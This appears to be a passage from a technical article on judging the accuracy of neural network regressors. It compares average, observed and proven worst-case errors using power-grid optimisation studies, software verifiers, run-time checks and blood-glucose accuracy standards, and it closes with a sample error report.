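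A larger Lipschitz constant doesn't solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, so the program has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray keeps the constant for the exact network and separately bounds how far the program can depart from it. The same approach works for a regressor, since

error of the program ≤ error of the exact network + largest effect of rounding.

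If a proof over the real numbers gives a bound of 0.040 and rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, the program's error is at most 0.041.

#### Verifying the code itself

A verifier can also analyse the program directly, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 claims about neural network code in the programming language C. Their polynomial-approximation networks are the closest to the regressors discussed here. The reference function is

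g(x) = 0.125x⁴ − 0.25x³ − 0.75x² + x + 0.5

for x between −2 and 3. They trained 16 ReLU networks on 100 points of this curve, with one to four hidden layers and 4 to 1,024 units per layer.

Each network was run on every 32-bit number in the range, about 2.2 billion input values, to find its largest error. That error is a proven bound for this program because the range contains no other input values. Two such input variables would have more than 10¹⁸ combinations, so the method is rarely practical for more than one.

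They then wrote six claims for each network. Each claim is that, in an interval of width 0.1 around the worst input, the output stays within a given distance of a straight-line approximation to g. Three of the claims are false because the distance is too small, and the other three are true. The verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per claim.

| Verifier | Correct verdicts out of 96 | Wrong verdicts |
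|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 45 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 6 | 0 |
| Six others | 0 | 0 |

Even the best verifier settled fewer than half of these claims, although each was about a network with one input on a short interval. CBMC also did better on these claims than it did overall. Across all 912 claims, it gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones. Every wrong verdict reported a violation that doesn't exist, which wastes time but doesn't certify a bad network.

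Another verifier, PeSCo, approved ten false claims. ESBMC made many such mistakes in its 2022 and 2023 versions because of a programming error, which its developers discovered only when Manino and colleagues released an earlier set of test claims. The 2024 version solved 162 claims correctly and made none of these mistakes. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no mistakes.

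#### Machine-checked proofs

Verifiers can have bugs, so it helps if a second, simpler program can check their reasoning. Proof assistants do this. They accept a theorem only if every step follows from stated assumptions, and users have to trust only a small part of the software.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a system for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean. They argue that the usual workflow makes it easy to prove something about the wrong network. A developer trains a network in one program and exports it to another format for a verifier, and each conversion can change a detail such as how the software pads an image. TorchLean uses one definition of the network for both running and proving, and includes an explicit description of 32-bit arithmetic. Other verifiers can still do the computationally intensive search, but Lean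 checks the interval or linear bounds they produce before accepting them.

These proofs don't cover all of the code. TorchLean can run networks on graphics processors, but it treats the code for them as external and doesn't verify it. Murray checked his theory of rounding errors in another proof assistant, Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python implementation issues his certificates. A bug in either could make a certificate wrong even though the mathematics behind it is correct.

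## Average, observed and computed worst-case errors compared on power grids

In their study of power grids, Venzke and colleagues measured the average error, the largest observed error and the computed worst-case error of the same networks, so the three can be compared directly.

### Predicting the cheapest generator settings

Grid operators have to meet demand at the lowest cost by choosing how much power each generator produces, within the limits of the generators and transmission lines. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow. Venzke and colleagues use a linear approximation, DC optimal power flow, which treats voltage magnitude as constant everywhere. Ordinary solvers can find the exact answer, but operators need answers for many scenarios close to real time, and a trained network can be about 100 times faster.

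The network receives the demand of each load, such as a town, and predicts the output of every generator except one. The remaining one, called the slack generator, supplies the difference between total demand and the others' output.

The correct answer comes from an optimisation, but a verifier can describe it without running one. Suppose generator A costs 10 euros per megawatt-hour, generator B costs 30, and each can produce up to 100 MW. If demand is 130 MW, the cheapest settings are 100 MW from A and 30 MW from B. One can recognise them as the cheapest because there is a price, here 30 euros, that satisfies three conditions:

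- a generator at full output costs no more than the price
- an idle generator costs no less than the price
- a generator in between costs exactly the price.

In a real grid, prices vary by location because of the line limits, but the same principle holds. For a linear problem, any settings that satisfy all the conditions are optimal. Each either/or in the conditions becomes a switch, like those that encode the ReLUs. The solver then searches over the demand, the network's answer and the correct answer together to maximize the gap between the two answers.

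### What the study found

Venzke and colleagues used seven test grids with 9 to 300 nodes (the points where lines, loads and generators connect). Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. For each grid, they sampled 100,000 demands and computed the correct settings, then used 80 percent of the samples for training and 20 percent for testing. They trained five networks per grid, each with three hidden layers of 50 units, and reported the averages.

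All errors in the table are percentages of a generator's range, the gap between its lowest and highest permitted output. The mean absolute error is averaged over generators and test demands. The next column finds the largest error of any generator for each test demand, then averages these errors over the demands. The observed maximum is the largest error across all 100,000 demands, including the training data.

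| Nodes | Loads | Mean absolute error | Average largest deviation | Observed maximum | Computed worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 6.2 | 64.4 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 18.6 |
| 118 | 99 | 0.31 | 3.35 | 35.0 | 265.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 0.61 | 4.08 | not reported | unsolved |
| 300 | 199 | 0.90 | 18.01 | not reported | unsolved |

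On the 118-node grid, the mean absolute error is only 0.31 percent, but the generator with the largest error is off by 3.35 percent for a typical demand and by 265.7 percent for at least one demand. This 265.7 percent error is more than seven times the largest deviation in the data and more than 800 times the mean absolute error.

Ranking networks by their observed maximum error can also give the wrong order. The observed maximum is four times lower for the 57-node grid than for the 30-node grid, but the computed worst case is almost three times higher.

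Clamping each prediction to its generator's range would limit most of these deviations to 100 percent. It wouldn't limit the slack generator's deviation, because changing that generator's output would leave supply and demand unequal. The slack generator had the worst deviation in 12 of the 25 networks for which Venzke and colleagues solved the problem.

They also computed how far the settings could break the grid's limits. On the 118-node grid, the worst violation of a generator limit was 149 MW in the data and 998 MW (23.5 percent of the grid's maximum load) in the computation. The worst violation of a line limit was 15.6 MW in the data and 511 MW in the computation. That ratio, 32.7, was the largest in the study. The average ratio for both kinds of limit was 6.7. The 57-node grid had no line violations in the data, and the solver found that none were possible.

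Costs were much less affected. On the 118-node grid, the network's settings cost at most 1.6 percent more than the optimum in the computed worst case, and the largest observed excess was 0.2 percent. But settings that break the limits can be cheaper than the true optimum, so settings with a small extra cost may still be unusable.

### Why sampling missed the worst demands

The gap between observed and computed errors was smallest on the grid with three loads. Suppose the worst demand is at a corner of the domain, where every load is at one of its two limits. With three loads, about 100 of 100,000 random demands have every load within a tenth of its range from its limit at that corner. With 99 loads, the chance that a random demand comes this close is 10⁻⁹⁹.

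Sampling many loads independently also rarely produces high or low total demand. Each load averages 80 percent of its maximum, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. If the 99 loads were equally large, the standard deviation of total demand would be 1.2 points, so practically all 100,000 samples would lie between 75 and 85 percent of the maximum. The actual loads differ in size, which widens this range somewhat, but the data still contain almost no samples with total demand near the grid's peak.

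Errors above the observed maximum are therefore rare under the sampling distribution. If the 20,000 test demands are independent draws, the rule of three limits the share of demands with such errors to about 0.015 percent. A demand within that share could still have an error of 265.7 percent.

### Shrinking the domain of use

To find out where the worst cases lay, Venzke and colleagues recomputed them on smaller domains for the grids with 39, 57 and 118 nodes. When they narrowed the range of each load from 60–100 percent to 68–92 percent, every computed worst-case error fell below 20 percent of its original value. They take this as evidence that the worst inputs lie at the boundary of the training domain, which is why they advise training on a wider one.

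The improvement is large, but the smaller domain excludes almost every demand in the original distribution. If 99 loads vary independently between 60 and 100 percent, the chance that all of them lie between 68 and 92 percent is about 10⁻²². The restriction therefore helps only an operator whose loads stay within the narrower limits.

An operator who needs the full range from 60 to 100 percent would have to train on a wider one, from about 47 to 113 percent if the proportions stay the same. Venzke and colleagues didn't sample above 100 percent because the problem then often has no solution, which leaves the network no correct answer to learn from. They also didn't retrain any networks on a wider domain. A network of the same size might become less accurate if it had to cover more demands.

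### How long the calculations took

The limit violations were fairly quick to compute. On a laptop, finding the range of each unit took 3.4 minutes on average, and solving for both kinds of violation took another 1.4 minutes. This worked on all seven grids.

The worst deviation from the optimum is harder to compute because the encoding must also include the optimality conditions. Each generator and line has two limits, and each limit needs a binary variable. For the 118-node grid, with 19 generators and 186 lines, that adds 410 binary variables to those for the neural network. Computing the worst deviation and the worst extra cost took 0.3 minutes on average for the four smallest grids and 25.6 minutes for the 118-node grid. For the 162- and 300-node grids, the solver didn't finish within three hours.

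### Units fixed from the data

Venzke and colleagues fixed any unit that was always on or always off in the data, which is safe only if the unit can't switch anywhere in the domain. On average, 17.1 percent of the hidden units were on for every sampled demand and 39.4 percent were always off, which left about 65 of the 150 units for the solver to determine.

The sampling makes it doubtful that all the fixed units stay in one state. For example, a unit that switches on when total demand reaches 95 percent of the maximum would be off in nearly all the data for the 118-node grid, but on at peak demand.

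The consequences depend on how the program fixes a unit. If it sets the unit's switch to "off" but keeps the associated inequalities, they force the unit's input z to be at most zero, which excludes every demand that would turn the unit on. The result is then the largest error over the remaining demands. This error does occur at an admissible demand, but there may be a larger one among the demands that were excluded.

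Alternatively, the program may replace the unit's output with zero and leave the demand unrestricted. The solver then covers the whole domain but analyses a slightly different network, so the result could be too high or too low. Running the original network on the demand the solver returns would show its actual error there.

If the program keeps the inequalities, the computed values can only be too low, so the finding that sampling badly underestimated the worst case still holds. But the claim that no demand produces a larger error needs further proof. The solver can provide it by maximising z over the whole domain for each unit that seems always off, and minimising z for each unit that seems always on. A unit can't switch if its maximum is at most zero or its minimum is at least zero. These calculations must not rely on other units that were fixed from the data.

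Venzke and colleagues already calculated such ranges to speed up the solver, so fixing only the units with a proven state would have required little extra preparation. But the final calculation might have taken much longer because more units would have kept their switches. The researchers don't mention proving the states they fixed. Readers can check how the program handled them in the published code, *Supplementary Data and Code for "Learning Optimal Power Flow"* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020).

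The encoding of the optimality conditions has a similar but probably less serious weakness. It uses a large constant, 100,000, to deactivate whichever of two alternative conditions doesn't apply. If the constant is too small, it can exclude valid answers. Venzke and colleagues checked that it didn't affect the solutions they found, but it could still have excluded a worse demand.

Later papers describe safer methods. Giraud and colleagues present the encoding with a switch for any unit whose calculated range includes both positive and negative values. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses optimisation to narrow each unit's range.

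### Training against violations

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) computed the worst deviation for the 162-node grid, which Venzke and colleagues had been unable to do. The 2021 networks used 60 hidden units instead of 150 to predict the generator settings, which probably made the problem easier. With ordinary training, the average largest deviation on this grid was 23.7 percent, compared with the worst deviation of 788 percent given earlier.

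Their results show that training can reduce one worst-case measure while raising another. On the 39-node grid, a penalty on all the optimality conditions reduced the worst generator violation from 365 to 133 MW and the worst line violation from 146 to 54 MW, but the worst deviation fell only from 78 to 69 percent. An exponential penalty on generator limits alone reduced the worst generator violation almost as much, to 144 MW, but raised the worst deviation to 86 percent. On the 118-node grid, the same exponential penalty reduced the worst generator violation from 572 to 177 MW and raised the worst deviation from 542 to 658 percent. It makes sense to choose the penalty according to which worst case matters in use.

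### Larger grids

Chen and colleagues computed worst-case extra costs for grids with up to 1,354 nodes. Their neural networks include layers that clamp each generator's output to its limits and then adjust the outputs so that supply equals demand. These outputs can still overload a line, but the cost includes a penalty for overloads.

They also found a simpler encoding that leaves out the optimality conditions. The solver chooses a demand and any permitted settings y, and maximises

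cost of the network's settings − cost of y.

To maximise this difference, the solver has to choose the cheapest y, so y is automatically the correct answer. For the 300-node grid, this reduced the number of switches from 861 to 325. This method works for costs but not for deviations, because a solver maximising the distance between the network's settings and y would choose the most distant y instead of the cheapest.

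Chen and colleagues let all loads rise or fall together by up to a share u, and each load vary by another 5 percentage points. The solver took about a minute on the 118-node grid, even with u at 20 percent. On the 300-node grid, it took 63 seconds with u at zero, seven minutes at 2 percent and almost three hours at 5 percent, and it didn't finish within six hours at 10 or 20 percent. It didn't finish on the 1,354-node grid at any u.

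The unfinished runs leave very wide gaps between the worst case found and the proven upper bound. With u at 20 percent, the solver found a worst extra cost of about $0.58 million for the 1,354-node grid, while the proven upper bound was $236 million.

The results also include a search that missed a known error. For the 300-node grid, the exact worst case at u = 5 percent is about $651,000. Every demand allowed at 5 percent is also allowed at 20 percent, so the worst case at 20 percent must be at least as high. Yet after six hours, the largest extra cost the solver had found at 20 percent was $583,000. A separate gradient search found $572,000 at both settings.

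### The full equations for alternating current

Real grids use alternating current, whose power flow equations are nonlinear. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2022), Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis included these equations in training and also determined worst-case violations. *Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees* (2024) describes a framework for verifying networks that solve the power flow equations but do not look for the cheapest settings.

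Giraud and colleagues report both test results and proven bounds, so readers can see how much penalizing a computed bound changed each. The table shows the worst violation of a generator's active power limit by networks that predict the voltage at every node. Violations are given as multiples of a fixed base value, usually 100 MW.

| Nodes | Ordinary training: largest in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proven bound | With penalty: largest in 5,000 tests | With penalty: proven bound |
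|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

For ordinary training, the proven bounds are too loose to be very useful. The bound of 3,820 units for the 793-node grid is about 29 times the grid's entire nominal load, assuming the usual base value. With the penalty, the worst case for the 118-node grid lies between 1.48 and 2.32, a range narrow enough to be informative.

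The penalty did not consistently lower the observed violations, and on the 57-node grid they tripled, so the lower bounds don't show that the actual worst cases are smaller.

The proven bounds for other quantities improved too. With the penalty, no admissible demand can make the 57-node network break a line limit. On the 793-node grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53 to 0.35 times the normal voltage. Giraud and colleagues say this may still be too high for widespread use. They consider voltages and line flows more important to guarantee than generator settings, which an operator can clamp.

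Giraud and colleagues also repeated the experiment with smaller domains. For networks that predict generator settings directly, nearly all the proven violations fell almost to zero, as they had for Venzke and colleagues. For the voltage networks, large bounds remained even on very small domains. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to loose bounds on the nonlinear equations, so the result doesn't show that the networks are inaccurate there.

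### Whether errors at the edge matter

The worst demands may never occur in practice, because real loads tend to rise and fall together. When every load can vary independently, the domain includes demands in which one town uses its maximum and the next town only 60 percent of its own. Giraud and colleagues therefore sample loads with a correlation of 0.75, although their proofs still cover every combination. Venzke and colleagues don't describe the worst demands in detail, so the error of 265.7 percent may belong to a combination that would never occur on a real grid.

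However, correlation between loads makes some edges of the domain more likely. On a cold evening, nearly all loads may approach their maximum at once, just when generators and lines have the least capacity to spare. This would be almost impossible if the loads varied independently, but it is a normal event for a grid operator. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis point out that operators especially need results that cover abnormal situations as well as normal ones. Low probability in the test data is therefore a poor reason to ignore an edge case.

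An operator can address both concerns by defining the domain more carefully. The method used by Venzke and colleagues works on any domain that linear inequalities can describe. For example, the operator could require every load, as a percentage of its maximum, to stay within 10 percentage points of the grid's average. That would exclude the case where one town is at 60 percent and the town next to it is at 100, but keep the evening when every town is close to 100.

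## Choosing the evidence a use needs and reporting it

A more careful definition of the domain makes a proof more relevant to a grid operator, but many people who use regressors don't need a proof at all. What they need depends on four questions:

- What does one large error cost?
- Can the program check each answer cheaply?
- Is there a reference function f, and a set X of admissible inputs that the program can enforce?
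- Can an adversary or an optimiser choose the inputs?

It makes sense to start with the consequences of an error. An analyst who corrects lines in echosounder recordings loses perhaps a minute to each bad line, however bad it is. If the network gets one line in 100 wrong, the analyst loses about 100 minutes per 10,000 lines, and the failure rate is all the analyst needs to know. The failure rate isn't enough for someone whose controller can wreck a machine with one wrong command.

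If a single error would have serious consequences, the next step is to look for an easy check, which can catch errors without any analysis of the network. A proof is necessary only if no such check exists, and it requires both f and X.

| The use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A large error costs little | Tolerance accuracy on realistic inputs, and a look at the failures |
| A large error is costly, but checking an answer is cheap | A check on every answer, with an exact method to fall back on |
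| A large error is costly, checking is expensive, and f and X are well defined | A proven bound over X |
| A large error is costly, checking is expensive, and f or X is missing | The old method, or a limit on what the network's output can do |

The bottom row applies to a network that predicts crop yields from noisy measurements. Nobody can prove a bound on its error, but a farmer can still use it to adjust the fertiliser dose by no more than 10 percent.

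A score on random inputs is of little use if an adversary or an optimiser picks the inputs. Nearly every input could then be a bad one, so even errors that do little harm individually add up, and the user needs a check or a proof. Checking takes less work with an optimiser. An engineer who wants the best of 10,000 designs has to check only the one with the best prediction and, if it fails, the runner-up.

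### Score or proof

People who rank models or explore a new problem rarely need a proof. A tolerance score can be computed for a network of any size and any runnable reference function, including a simulator with no usable formula. With 10,000 test inputs, it can distinguish two models whose scores differ by a percentage point, and anyone can repeat the test. Unlike a proven bound, it also measures typical performance, provided that the test inputs resemble the real ones. If the answers are then checked, the score is the share that the user can keep.

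Errors that exceed the tolerance could be of any size. Reporting the whole curve of A(τ), the largest observed error and an upper limit on the failure rate should be enough for someone who only needs to know how often the network fails, but not for someone who needs to know how large an error can get.

A proof covers every input in X, including those nobody thought to test and those an optimiser picks, so it holds for any distribution on X. It also lets another engineer design the rest of the system knowing only the network's error bound. Bemporad, for example, treats a control network's error as a bounded disturbance. Suppose a controller removes 10 percent of any deviation from its target at each step, and the network's error adds at most E. A deviation d then becomes at most 0.9d + E, so a system that starts on target never strays further than 10E, which is 0.4 when E = 0.04. Knowing that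 99.9 percent of the errors are below 0.04 gives no such limit, because one of the remaining errors could be 5 and move the system by 5.

For a safety function, a bound in one direction can be enough. Suppose f(x) ≤ 0 means that the state x is safe, and a simpler function stands in for f. Bemporad searches for the lowest value that the simpler function takes at any unsafe state. If that value is −0.08, the program accepts a state only when the function returns less than −0.08. It then never accepts an unsafe state, and its only possible errors are rejections of safe ones. In a test on an irregular two-dimensional region, he had to lower the threshold from zero by 0.078 for a maximum of ten linear functions and by 0.036 for a small convex network. As with his other bounds, the guarantee depends on the search finding the true minimum.

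Proofs, however, take a lot of computing. A few hours is reasonable for a network that will run for years, since a single proof covers every later call. But the developer has to repeat the proof after each retraining, and for the larger power grids the solver didn't finish.

Loose bounds seem to be a more serious problem in practice. But penalising the bound during training made some of the power-grid bounds far tighter, so a developer who wants a useful proof should plan for it before training the network.

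The objection that proofs give too much weight to improbable inputs is weaker, because it holds only if inputs arrive by chance. If X contains combinations of input values that can't occur, the remedy is to redraw X to exclude them.

A better reason for skipping a proof is that f itself may be inaccurate. Behler and colleagues note that general-purpose interatomic potentials often match the quantum-mechanical calculation they approximate more closely than that calculation matches experiments. Halving a bound on the smaller of those two errors would achieve very little.

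Much of the disagreement over what evidence is needed is about whether anything will catch a bad prediction before it does harm. If there is such a check, a tolerance-based accuracy score is usually enough, which is a good reason to build the check first.

### Checking each answer at run time

For a network that inverts matrices, a program can check every answer as follows.

1. Test whether the input matrix M belongs to X. If it doesn't, send it to an exact solver.
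2. Run the network to get a predicted inverse P.
3. Multiply P by M and measure how far the product is from the identity matrix I.
4. If the distance is at most ε, release P. Otherwise run the exact solver.

P differs from the true inverse by (PM − I)M⁻¹, so the size of PM − I limits the relative error of P in any norm that satisfies ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖. Every answer the program releases therefore either comes from the exact solver or has a relative error of at most ε. This worst-case guarantee holds for the whole program on every input, including an adversary's. It requires one matrix multiplication and no analysis of the network.

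The norm affects how strong the guarantee is. If Charton divides by the norm of the identity, a 5×5 product that passes at his 5 percent tolerance can differ from the identity by a total of up to 0.25, which guarantees only that the relative error is at most 25 percent. Guaranteeing 5 percent in this norm requires a total of at most 0.05, which is his 1 percent tolerance. His best inversion model passes 90 percent of the time at the 5 percent tolerance and 60 percent of the time at the 1 percent tolerance.

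#### What it costs

The average cost per answer is

network + check + (rejection rate × exact solver).

If the exact solver takes 100 units of time, the network and the check take 1 unit each, and 10 percent of answers are rejected, the program takes 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 units on average. This is about eight times faster than always using the solver. Running the solver on rejected answers takes 10 of those 12 units, so at this rejection rate the program could be at most ten times faster, even if the network and the check took no time at all.

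| Rejection rate | Average cost | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 33 times |
| 10% | 12 | 8.3 times |
| 40% | 42 | 2.4 times |

The slowest answers take 102 units, slightly longer than with the solver alone, so a controller with a fixed deadline still needs hardware fast enough for the exact solver. Rejections may also come in long runs.

The scheme saves no computation in matrix inversion, because checking the answer means multiplying two matrices, which takes about as many operations as inverting one. Testing the condition number first takes no less computation. Charton says he doesn't advocate replacing the standard algorithms, because numerical packages are faster, more accurate and better with large matrices.

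Checking a solution is worthwhile when it takes much less computation than solving the problem. Solving one system Mx = b with 1,000 unknowns by standard elimination takes about 333 million multiplications, while multiplying M by a proposed solution takes 1 million. However, a small residual, the difference between that product and b, does not guarantee a small error in the solution. Take the earlier diagonal matrix M with entries 10 and 0.1, where b = (1, 0) and the correct solution is (0.1, 0). If the network outputs (0.1, 0.1), multiplying by M gives (1, 0.01), which differs from b by only 1 percent, but the solution is off by 100 percent. The condition number of M is 100, so the relative error can be up to 100 times the relative residual. A program that checks only the residual therefore needs a limit on the condition number to guarantee anything about the solution's accuracy.

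A check can also accept answers to an easier problem. Charton tested the same predicted eigenvalues and eigenvectors in two ways. When he checked whether the eigenvectors turn the input matrix into a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, 91.1 percent passed at 5 percent tolerance. When he checked whether the predicted matrices multiply back to the input, 95.7 percent passed. He regards the second as a weaker problem because vectors can pass without being properly orthogonal.

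#### What to do with a rejected answer

A rejected answer may still be a good starting point for a more accurate calculation. Behler and colleagues describe searches for stable arrangements of atoms and the transition states between them, in which a learned potential does most of the search and a quantum-mechanical calculation refines the result. This can reduce the computation needed for the search by up to 90 percent, and the final answer is nominally as accurate as the quantum-mechanical method. They are wary of relying on learned potentials alone for transition states, where training data are hardest to collect.

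The guarantee still depends on the checking code being correct and on the exact solver finding an answer. If the program has no equation it can use to check an answer, it can only use warning signs such as disagreement between several networks, which catch some failures but don't provide a guarantee.

### What standards require of the misses

Blood-glucose meters are usually right but occasionally badly wrong, and a false reading can lead someone with diabetes to take the wrong dose of insulin. Some regulators have written rules for these meters that combine a tolerance score with limits on the misses. The developer of a neural network regressor could copy this approach.

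#### Home meters

The international standard is ISO 15197:2013. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2013) announced that it tightened the required accuracy from within 20 percent to within 15 percent. Under the standard, 95 percent of results must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of the reference when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15 percent when it is higher. The two limits are equal at 100 mg/dL, so this is a relative tolerance with an absolute floor of 15 mg/dL.

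The standard also requires 99 percent of results to fall in the two safest zones of an error grid, a chart that sorts pairs of true and measured values by the harm that the resulting treatment could do. Judging errors by their potential harm is sensible, but this requirement sets no limit on errors in the remaining 1 percent. ISO's catalogue page for the standard, *In vitro diagnostic test systems* (2013), lists this edition as still current after a review in 2018. A replacement is being drafted, and a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *In vitro diagnostic test systems*, dates the start of the ballot on a committee draft to January 2026.

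The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't think the ISO criteria protect home users well enough, partly because of how they treat low glucose. In its nonbinding guidance, *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use* (2020), the FDA recommends that 95 percent of results fall within 15 percent and 99 percent within 20 percent over the meter's whole range, with no fixed mg/dL allowance for low readings. At 50 mg/dL, the 15 percent limit is 7.5 mg/dL, half of what ISO allows.

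Several of the other recommendations would suit a regressor:

- At least 350 users test the meter themselves, and the manufacturer submits all the data, including error codes.
- The results table gives the shares within 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, which is a coarse version of the curve of A(τ).
- For every result off by more than 20 percent, the manufacturer explains the error and argues that it is safe even "when billions of tests are performed".
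- If the meter is inaccurate at very low glucose, the manufacturer can raise the bottom of its stated range, but the range should normally still cover 50 to 400 mg/dL.
- Outside its range, the meter shows an error code instead of a number.

The call to consider billions of tests is useful because a small percentage of errors can still mean many bad readings. If 1 percent of a billion results are off by more than 20 percent, 10 million readings are bad. The rule about the range stops a manufacturer from achieving high accuracy by shrinking X until it contains no difficult cases.

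The meter shows the error code based on its own measurement, so the code protects users less than a true test of the input would. If the true value is 40 and the meter measures 90, no code appears. The FDA prefers designs that lock the user out when something is wrong, and accepts a warning only where a lock-out isn't feasible.

#### Continuous sensors

Continuous glucose sensors can feed their readings straight into an automated insulin pump, with nobody looking at each number. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets binding requirements for them. These are the ones for adults:

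| Sensor reading | Narrow tolerance | Wide tolerance | Must never occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL | True value above 180 |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | No rule |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | True value below 70 |

More than 87 percent of all readings must also be within 20 percent. When glucose is truly falling fast, at most 1 percent of readings may show it rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute, and the same limit applies in reverse.

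The percentages apply to the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval, so a sensor can't pass because of a lucky result in a small sample. Showing that more than 99 percent of readings are within 40 percent takes at least 299 independent readings, even if none of them miss. The guidance for home meters uses only the share observed in the study, so a meter that misses the 15 percent tolerance on 17 of 350 tests passes, although its true failure rate could be about 7 percent.

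The table is arranged by the sensor's reading rather than the true value. This is the right choice for anyone who has to act on the output, because only the reading is available to the patient or the pump. The developer of a regressor could likewise report separate scores for low, middle and high predictions.

The bans cover the most dangerous mistakes, such as a high reading that prompts a dose of insulin when glucose is already low. The evidence for them is a clinical study in which the mistake didn't happen, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee. If a study has 1,000 independent high readings and no such mistake, then by the rule of three, it could still occur on up to 0.3 percent of high readings. Stronger evidence seems hard to get, because no formula describes what a sensor does in every human body.

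#### Aviation

Guidance for aviation is broader. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which extends earlier guidance for systems that enhance human capabilities (Level 1) to a second level of application. EASA names learning assurance, explainability and an ethics-based assessment among the foundations of trustworthy AI in aviation. Learning assurance is, broadly, evidence that the training process has produced a model fit for its task. For a regressor, this would include error measurements and proofs.

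### A model report

A very small regressor can show what a report should contain. The network

f̂(x) = 1 − (2/3)·ReLU(x − 1) + (1/3)·ReLU(x − 1.5)

approximates 1/x for x from 1 to 2, which is matrix inversion for a 1×1 matrix. Its relative error is |x·f̂(x) − 1|, the same quantity that a run-time check would measure. The test results below are the ones to expect from a random test of this size.

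| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference function | 1/x, from 64-bit division |
| Required accuracy | Relative error of at most 5% |
| Admissible inputs | Every x from 1 to 2 |
| Test distribution | 10,000 independent inputs, uniform from 1 to 2 |
| Tolerance accuracy | 9.5% at 0.5%; 20.4% at 1%; 53.9% at 2%; 73.5% at 3%; 90.0% at 4%; 100% at 5% |
| Confidence | 95% interval at 2% tolerance: 52.9% to 54.9%. At 5% tolerance: failure rate below 0.03% |
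| Largest observed error | 4.17%, at x = 1.25 |
| Search | Gradient ascent from 20 random starts. Largest error found: 4.17%, at x = 1.25. The other starts led to 2.08%, at x = 1.75 |
| Proven bound | 4.17% for every x from 1 to 2, including rounding in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Run-time checks | The program rejects any input outside the range and anything that isn't a number. It doesn't check individual answers |

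The proof is short. From 1 to 1.5, the error x·f̂(x) − 1 equals (3 − 2x)(x − 1)/3, which has a maximum of 1/24, or 4.17 percent, at x = 1.25. From 1.5 to 2, it equals (2x − 3)(2 − x)/6, which has a maximum of 1/48 at x = 1.75. Rounding changes these figures by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

The largest observed error and the proven bound agree, so the worst-case error is known. Since it is below the required 5 percent, checking each answer would add nothing. Accuracy is low at the 1 and 2 percent tolerances, so a potential user has no reason to expect more than the stated accuracy.

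The report on a larger network will usually be less complete. If there is no proof, the entry should read "none" rather than be left out of the table. A number found by search belongs in the row for searches, with the method and the number of evaluations, and the developer shouldn't call it a guarantee. If the output is a vector or a matrix, the report also has to give the norm used to measure the error.

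#### Two misleading reports

The network with a spike near x = 0.3 will pass a random test of 10,000 inputs about nine times in ten. Its developer could then write, quite sincerely:

> The network is 100 percent accurate, with a maximum error of zero.

This leaves out the tolerance, the distribution and the sample size, and "maximum error" sounds like a claim about every input. A better version is:

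> On 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the network's relative error never exceeded 5 percent. With 95 percent confidence, it exceeds 5 percent on fewer than 0.03 percent of such inputs. We have not searched for larger errors or proved a bound.

The last sentence might prompt someone to examine the weights, which are large enough to be suspicious, and so to find the spike.

The other example concerns the network for 1/x:

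> Formally verified: the relative error never exceeds 4.17 percent.

The proof is correct, but it covers only inputs from 1 to 2. For x = 3 the network returns 1/6 instead of 1/3, an error of 50 percent, and for x = 3.5 it returns zero. The corrected version is:

> For every input from 1 to 2, in 32-bit arithmetic, the relative error is at most 4.17 percent. The program rejects all other inputs.

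A user who needs 1/3 can still use the network. The program can halve 3 to get 1.5, run the network on 1.5 and halve the result, which gives 1/3 with no error beyond rounding.
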